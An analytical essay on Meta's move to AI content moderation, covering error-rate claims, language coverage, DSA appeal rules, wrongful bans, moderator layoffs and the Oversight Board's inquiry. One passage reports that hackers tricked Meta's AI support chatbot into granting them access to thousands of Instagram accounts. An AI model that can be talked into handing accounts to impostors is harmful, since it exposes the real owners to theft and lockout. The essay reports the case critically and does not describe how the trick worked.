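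Meta also said in the 2025 report that it made mistakes on fewer than one in 1,000 of all items posted. Both figures can be right, because Meta removes under 1 percent of posts. But users post hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, so an error rate just under one in 1,000 could still mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

Precision is a limited measure. Meta's labellers apply Meta's own reading of its rules, and they review only content the company acted on, so precision doesn't account for violations Meta left up. A quarterly average also hides short rises in errors, such as one in the last quarter of 2025, when a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

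Whitelaw ended his part of the March episode with a similar failure at Tumblr, where an automated system had taken down many users' accounts. He remarked that the podcast had covered that kind of story many times before. A few minutes earlier, Masnick had argued that AI might make different mistakes from people, not necessarily more, and that some might be easier to correct. The Meta bug fits that argument fairly well. A software fault can affect a huge number of people in an afternoon, but once engineers find it, they can look up the affected posts and restore them together. When thousands of reviewers each misjudge a few posts, there is no list of the mistakes to work from.

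### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

After Meta cut its moderation staff, employees told the Guardian that the company's new AI systems missed nuance and removed posts they should have left alone. Meta rejected the criticism in a November 2026 statement quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The company said that in its latest tests, the systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10 percent more violations.

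Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly, which is roughly Meta's published precision. If a mistake means a wrongful removal, the AI would remove 990 posts rightly and 87 wrongly. Its precision would be about 92 percent, compared with 90 percent for the human reviewers. At Meta's size, that would spare a great many users a wrongful removal, but the gain is much smaller than those Meta advertised in March, when it reported over 60 percent fewer mistakes and twice as many violations caught for sexual solicitation. If the two sets of tests are at all comparable, the gains in most other areas must have been far smaller, and in some the AI may have done worse than people.

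The statement leaves out most of what a reader would need to judge it. Meta did not define a mistake or give the number of posts in the tests. It also didn't specify which humans the AI had outperformed, and new contractors are easier to outperform than the experienced reviewers it mentioned in March. It didn't break the average down by policy or language, or weight errors by how much harm they do.

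Outside counts can't fill these gaps. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. The figures come from bdnews24's summary of the Guardian story, *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate rose about sixfold, but the group may be hearing about more cases as it becomes better known. The totals also don't show how many of the accounts had broken a rule or whether AI made the decision.

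### What 98 percent covers

Whitelaw's doubts about languages are better supported than his use of the User Rights figures. On the podcast, he took Meta to mean that its systems could judge content properly for 98 percent of users. Meta claimed only that the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, and it gave no accuracy figure for any of those languages. Someone in Dakar who speaks French and Wolof could count towards the 98 percent because of her French, even if she posts only in Wolof.

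It is also hard to tell how much coverage has grown, because Meta gave the old figure as a number of languages and the new one as a share of people. Most of its users may already have spoken one of the 80 or so languages it covered before.

Meta claims that the systems understand cultural nuance, including regional slang, code words and the meanings of emoji. As an example, Meta describes how its AI spotted a fake website posing as a well-known sporting goods shop. The clues were a real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. That's a useful catch, but it involved no slang or knowledge of a foreign culture.

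AI moderation is probably less accurate in some languages than in others, because language models are trained on far more text in English than in most other languages. Posts that mix languages in one sentence, or spell a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, are also likely to be harder to moderate. Usage varies within a language too. A British slang word for a cigarette is an anti-gay slur in the United States, so a model trained mostly on American usage may flag a British post about smoking as hate speech. Public evidence on newer tools is also limited, since Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only in English.

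The results are also hard to check, which makes Whitelaw's fourth point stronger than he made it. To find out whether a model is accurate in Wolof, Meta needs people who read Wolof to label a set of test posts. If it never had reviewers for a language, it probably also lacks people qualified to check the AI's work. Meta samples content in "multiple languages" for its precision figure and is still working to expand coverage, but it publishes one global estimate for each platform.

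The 13 percent reduction in mistakes that Meta reported in November could hide worse results in some languages. If people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, the AI could make 20 percent fewer than they do in the languages that account for nine-tenths of posts, and 50 percent more in the rest, and still make 13 percent fewer overall. This split is invented, but it would match the employees' description of tools that had particular trouble outside English. Their accounts are anonymous and come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, but they are the only descriptions from inside the company that its press office didn't write.

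Whitelaw's objection leaves out what the AI would replace. In a language where Meta had no reviewers, threats and scams may have stayed up because nobody could read the reports about them, and even a mediocre model could catch some of those. The same model might also remove innocent posts. Speakers of that language could be better protected and more often silenced, and to show which effect was larger, Meta would need to publish how often the model missed harmful posts and how often it removed innocent ones in each language.

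## Appeals and the future of human moderators

Even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, it will still make many at Meta's scale, and somebody has to correct them. In the EU, Article 20 of the DSA requires all but the smallest platforms to give users at least six months after a removal, suspension or similar decision to complain for free. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions.

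The rule lets the platform use any software it likes to make the first decision. It is also vague about how closely a person must supervise the handling of complaints. Supervision can mean that a reviewer spends ten minutes on a case or, arguably, that they approve a screenful of the model's answers with a click.

Platforms could give each appeal more than a click. If a person spent one minute on each of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed under the DSA, the reviews would take 2.75 million hours, or about 1,700 years of full-time work, shared among all the platforms. That would be expensive, but some of the world's richest companies could afford it.

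### Whitelaw's blocked links

In *An Appeal a Day Keeps the Censor Away*, an October 2024 episode, Masnick and Whitelaw discussed users who couldn't get a mistake corrected. Whitelaw had been one of them. LinkedIn had blocked links to *Everything in Moderation* after mistaking the site for malware. He exchanged six or seven emails with a representative, who told him the links were working and then asked about his site's security certificate. LinkedIn eventually sent him to VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that combines warnings from many security companies, and then to the company in Hanoi whose warning had caused the block. The company agreed it was a false positive but was slow to act. He finally reached it through a nearly defunct Facebook page, and about three hours later he could post his links again.

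Whitelaw told this as a story about AI moderation, although an ordinary malware blacklist could also have blocked him. It's more useful as a warning about human review. He could talk to a person from early on, but that person apparently couldn't see why the system had blocked him, let alone overrule it.

The hosts also blamed AI for a run of strange decisions on Instagram and Threads. Meta had punished users for the word "cracker", which can be a slur, even when they meant the snack. It had also suspended a journalist for being under 13 and rejected the identity document that proved otherwise. But Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, soon attributed at least some of the errors to human reviewers who had judged posts without seeing the conversation around them.

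Whitelaw worried most that users needed connections to get help. He knew somebody on LinkedIn's trust and safety team. A social media consultant with a similar problem had tagged Mosseri and got a reply within hours, while other people with the same complaint were stuck. Masnick shared this concern but pointed out that people also complain about correct decisions. He had recently joined the board of the social network Bluesky, and users kept asking him to remove labels that its moderators had applied to their accounts. He said it is difficult to design a system that lets only the good complaints through.

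### A choice of judges

Appeals Centre Europe had just been announced when the episode was recorded, with $15 million from the trust behind the Oversight Board, the body Meta created to review its most difficult moderation decisions. Users would pay €5 and get it back if they won. It was the fourth dispute body to launch under the DSA, after those in Germany, Hungary and Malta. Whitelaw called the arrangement a "massive shift" and relayed Hunsberger's view that it was the biggest change in user appeals since the report button. He also mentioned her idea that bodies might specialise, for instance in hate speech against LGBTQ people.

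Masnick was interested but more cautious. He had studied labour relations at university and knew that arbitrators in the United States tended to favour companies, because a company might bring thousands of cases and an individual only one.

Under the DSA, appeals bodies could instead be biased toward users, because users choose which body hears their case. Whitelaw said people would look for the one most likely to "deliver you the outcome that you most want". He meant this as an attraction, but bodies that depend on users for business have a reason to side with them, which gives platforms an excuse to ignore the rulings.

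Masnick suggested that a dispute body could in theory have dealt with the LinkedIn block. But the DSA protects users in the EU, and Whitelaw appears to be based in London, so he may not qualify. When the two discussed Meta's plans in March 2026, Masnick had the impression that the dispute bodies could take many more cases, so they might cope with some increase in mistakes.

### When AI answers the complaint

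In May 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support chatbot into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, puts the number of accounts at about 20,000. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, writes that hackers used the chatbot to target 34,000 accounts, which may include failed attempts. The podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech covered the attack in *Generous to a Default*, which Techdirt posted on 5 June.

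This failure was more serious than the invented answer about MetaMind that Whitelaw got in March, because the support chatbot could change who controlled an account. Its task is also hard, because an owner who has lost her phone and a thief pretending to be her will tell much the same story. Stricter checks stop more thieves but also keep more owners locked out. Impostors fool human support staff too, but a trick that fools one employee may fail on the next, while the same trick can work on a chatbot thousands of times before an engineer fixes the fault.

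The New York Times reported on wrongful bans in July. Constantin retells the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband from Portugal and had nearly a million followers. In March, Meta flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion, citing its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she could not request another review. According to Constantin, the appeal was automated.

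Hanson was in the EU, so that refusal broke the DSA's rule if no qualified person supervised it. She could also have gone to an out-of-court body, and the DSA requires platforms to tell users about that option when they reject a complaint.

The rule also makes practical sense, because an appeal is useful only if the second judge is unlikely to repeat the first one's mistake. If 1,000 people appeal against wrongful bans, a reviewer who looks at each case afresh and gets one in ten wrong will leave 100 of them banned. The model that made the original decisions, given the same evidence and policy, could leave nearly all 1,000 banned. A different model, or the same one with new evidence, might do much better, so automated appeals could still be useful. But a platform should have to show that its second check catches the errors of the first.

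Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took over the accounts. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the Times stepped in. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals. An earlier episode of the podcast, *Move Fast And Mistake Things*, included a story about Instagram wrongly accusing users of breaking its rules, according to Techdirt's show notes.

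Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the company's older tools had made all five bans the Times asked about. That may mean the new models didn't cause those bans, but it doesn't excuse the appeals process, which failed regardless of which tool made the first decision.

Rodney's experience supports what Whitelaw said in 2024 about needing connections, but even connections may have been becoming less useful by November 2026. Harrison Dupré quotes a Guardian report in which one Meta employee said that people who knew somebody at the company still struggled to reach anyone who could help. Another employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed.

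### The people who did the work

Whitelaw had covered moderators' working conditions well before these cuts. In a September 2023 item on Sama, the outsourcing firm in Kenya, he referred readers back to edition 153 for the lawsuits against Meta there and to edition 199 for the African Content Moderators Union, which he called the first collective of its kind.

More than 150 workers voted to form the union at a meeting in Nairobi in May 2023. By October it had about 400 members, according to BusinessLIVE's *African content moderators push big tech on rights in union move* (2023). Most were Kenyan, but others had come to Nairobi from countries such as Nigeria, Ethiopia and South Africa. Context's *Mental trauma* identifies poor pay, short contracts and too little mental health support as the main complaints of moderators in countries like Kenya. Sama said it supported its employees' right to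 unionise.

Richard Mathenge, one of the union's organisers, had also worked on training AI at Sama, which complicates the idea that AI will relieve these workers. People have to view and label examples of abuse to train a model to recognise it. Each labelled example can spare many later reviewers from seeing similar material, so total exposure should fall, but moderators may end up doing the labelling.

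The notes for the October 2024 episode link to a Nikkei Asia report that TikTok was laying off hundreds of people in Malaysia as it moved towards AI moderation. Whitelaw mentioned the move to automation but not the lost jobs, because he was concerned with users who couldn't contest a decision. In August 2025 TikTok also put several hundred moderation jobs in London at risk. It planned to send some of that work to other European offices and outside suppliers rather than hand it all to AI.

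Whitelaw's hope that AI would spare moderators terrible material is compatible with the suspicion he passed on about Meta saving money, since a company can help its workers for selfish reasons. But dismissal is a poor way to spare them the material, because a moderator in Nairobi who loses her job also loses her pay.

A company that cared most about its reviewers would automate the most distressing material first and keep some reviewers on to handle appeals. If it cared most about money, it would start with the material that took the most paid hours to review. Figures on which kinds of content AI had taken over, and what happened to the people who used to review it, would help show which motive was stronger.

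Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the writer Charles Arthur on an apparent dilemma: human moderation traumatises the workers and draws public disapproval, while AI moderation draws complaints about lost jobs and accountability. Heer agrees that Meta will be criticised either way but thinks it brought this on itself by building such enormous platforms. The dilemma is less strict than Arthur suggests, because most of the complaints from Kenya were about pay, contracts and care, which an employer can improve with or without AI.

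### Ninety percent of the work

Across the company, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in spring 2026, a tenth of its workforce, and moved another 7,000 people to other roles, according to The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Constantin reports that the people laid off included some who judged accounts and handled appeals.

In June the Financial Times reported that AI was doing half of Meta's content review tasks and that the company wanted to reach 90 percent by the end of the year. Hutchinson's headline changes this to 90 percent of staff, which is a different claim. Out of 100 reviews, perhaps 90 are easy and take one minute each, while 10 are hard and take five minutes each, for a total of 140 minutes. If AI does the 90 easy reviews, people still have 50 minutes of work, so the need for staff falls by 64 percent. If it does only 50 of them, as it might have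 by June, the need falls by 36 percent.

These timings are invented, but they help us judge what employees told the Guardian in November. One described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. In this example, a two-thirds cut would be about right once Meta reached its target but much too deep before then. The comparison is rough because the affected teams may have done more than review posts.

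Roberts had already given the figures in Meta's reply, including the 13 percent fewer mistakes, in July. The "latest tests" that Meta cited in November were therefore at least four months old, unless newer ones had produced identical results. Even if the tests were recent, an average from them doesn't address the complaint that there are too few people to fix the mistakes that remain.

Whitelaw made his remarks in March, before the layoffs. The layoffs make the suspicion he passed on more plausible, since Meta cut reviewers while it was still expanding the system meant to replace them. They don't establish Meta's motive, because a company that sincerely believed its AI was better would also need fewer reviewers.

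### Can people keep the hard cases?

OpenAI wanted human moderators to concentrate on difficult cases, and many companies describe the future of moderation in this way. But the model usually has to identify those cases. It can pass a post to a person when it has low confidence about whether the post is a threat, but if it makes a mistake with high confidence, nobody sees the case unless a user complains.

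Masnick helped make a video game, *Moderator Mayhem*, that joked about this. At one point the player's employer switches on an AI system and promises that only higher-level appeals will now get through. The player then receives a stream of the AI's silly errors, such as misunderstood words. Masnick told Whitelaw that he later wondered whether the joke was unfair, because AI moderation had become quite good. The "cracker" bans then made the joke look accurate again.

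Training is another difficulty. Reviewers learn a policy partly by applying it to hundreds of ordinary posts and seeing where colleagues disagree. If AI handles the ordinary posts, new reviewers will start with cases that used to go to experienced ones. A company could have trainees practise on old cases with known answers, but it would have to pay them for work that doesn't reduce the number of posts awaiting review. In 2019, Whitelaw objected to the idea that anybody can do this job, and his objection applies even more if reviewers see only the unusual cases.

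The work could also become more distressing for those who remain. Here is an invented service before and after AI takes over 90 percent of its reviews:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 100 | 20 |
| Posts each reviewer sees per day | 400 | 200 |
| Disturbing posts people see per day, in total | 2,000 | 800 |
| Disturbing posts per reviewer per day | 20 | 40 |

Total exposure falls by 60 percent, so Whitelaw's hope is met for reviewers as a group. But each remaining reviewer sees twice as many disturbing posts as before, with fewer harmless ones in between. The result depends on which posts the AI passes to people. If it handled nearly all the graphic material itself and left people to settle arguments about satire, everyone would be better off.

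People may also defer to AI. Dratsch and colleagues tested this with radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Very experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of scans correctly when a suggestion they believed came from an AI was right, but only about 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80 percent to 20. Moderators do different work, but they often have only seconds to decide and are probably less confident about overruling the system than a senior doctor is.

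A platform can reduce the problem by hiding the model's decision until the reviewer has made her own, or by planting known errors to see whether she catches them. Both take extra time. Without such precautions, a platform might formally comply with the DSA's rule while its reviewers approved nearly all of the model's decisions. That makes the out-of-court bodies more valuable, since their staff don't work for the platform and don't have to keep up with its queue.

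### The Oversight Board's inquiry

On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board asked the public for evidence on several of these problems. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) announces research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. The Board wants to know how LLMs compare with classifiers and human reviewers, how they perform in languages with little training data, and how a system should decide which posts to pass to people. It also asks how companies should explain AI decisions, handle appeals and have their systems audited.

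The Board had welcomed Meta's plans in March, partly because AI could spare reviewers some psychological harm. It also warned that LLMs can be biased, invent things, and misread sarcasm and coded language, and it doubted whether they could be trusted in a crisis. It called for independent oversight of the change and for enough data to judge the results.

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system, a level of access few other outsiders have. Its findings could be much better informed than anything Whitelaw or Masnick could work out from press releases, but readers may have to take some of them on trust, even though Meta set up and funds the Board. The Board's list of topics for public comment leaves out reviewers' training, pay and working conditions.
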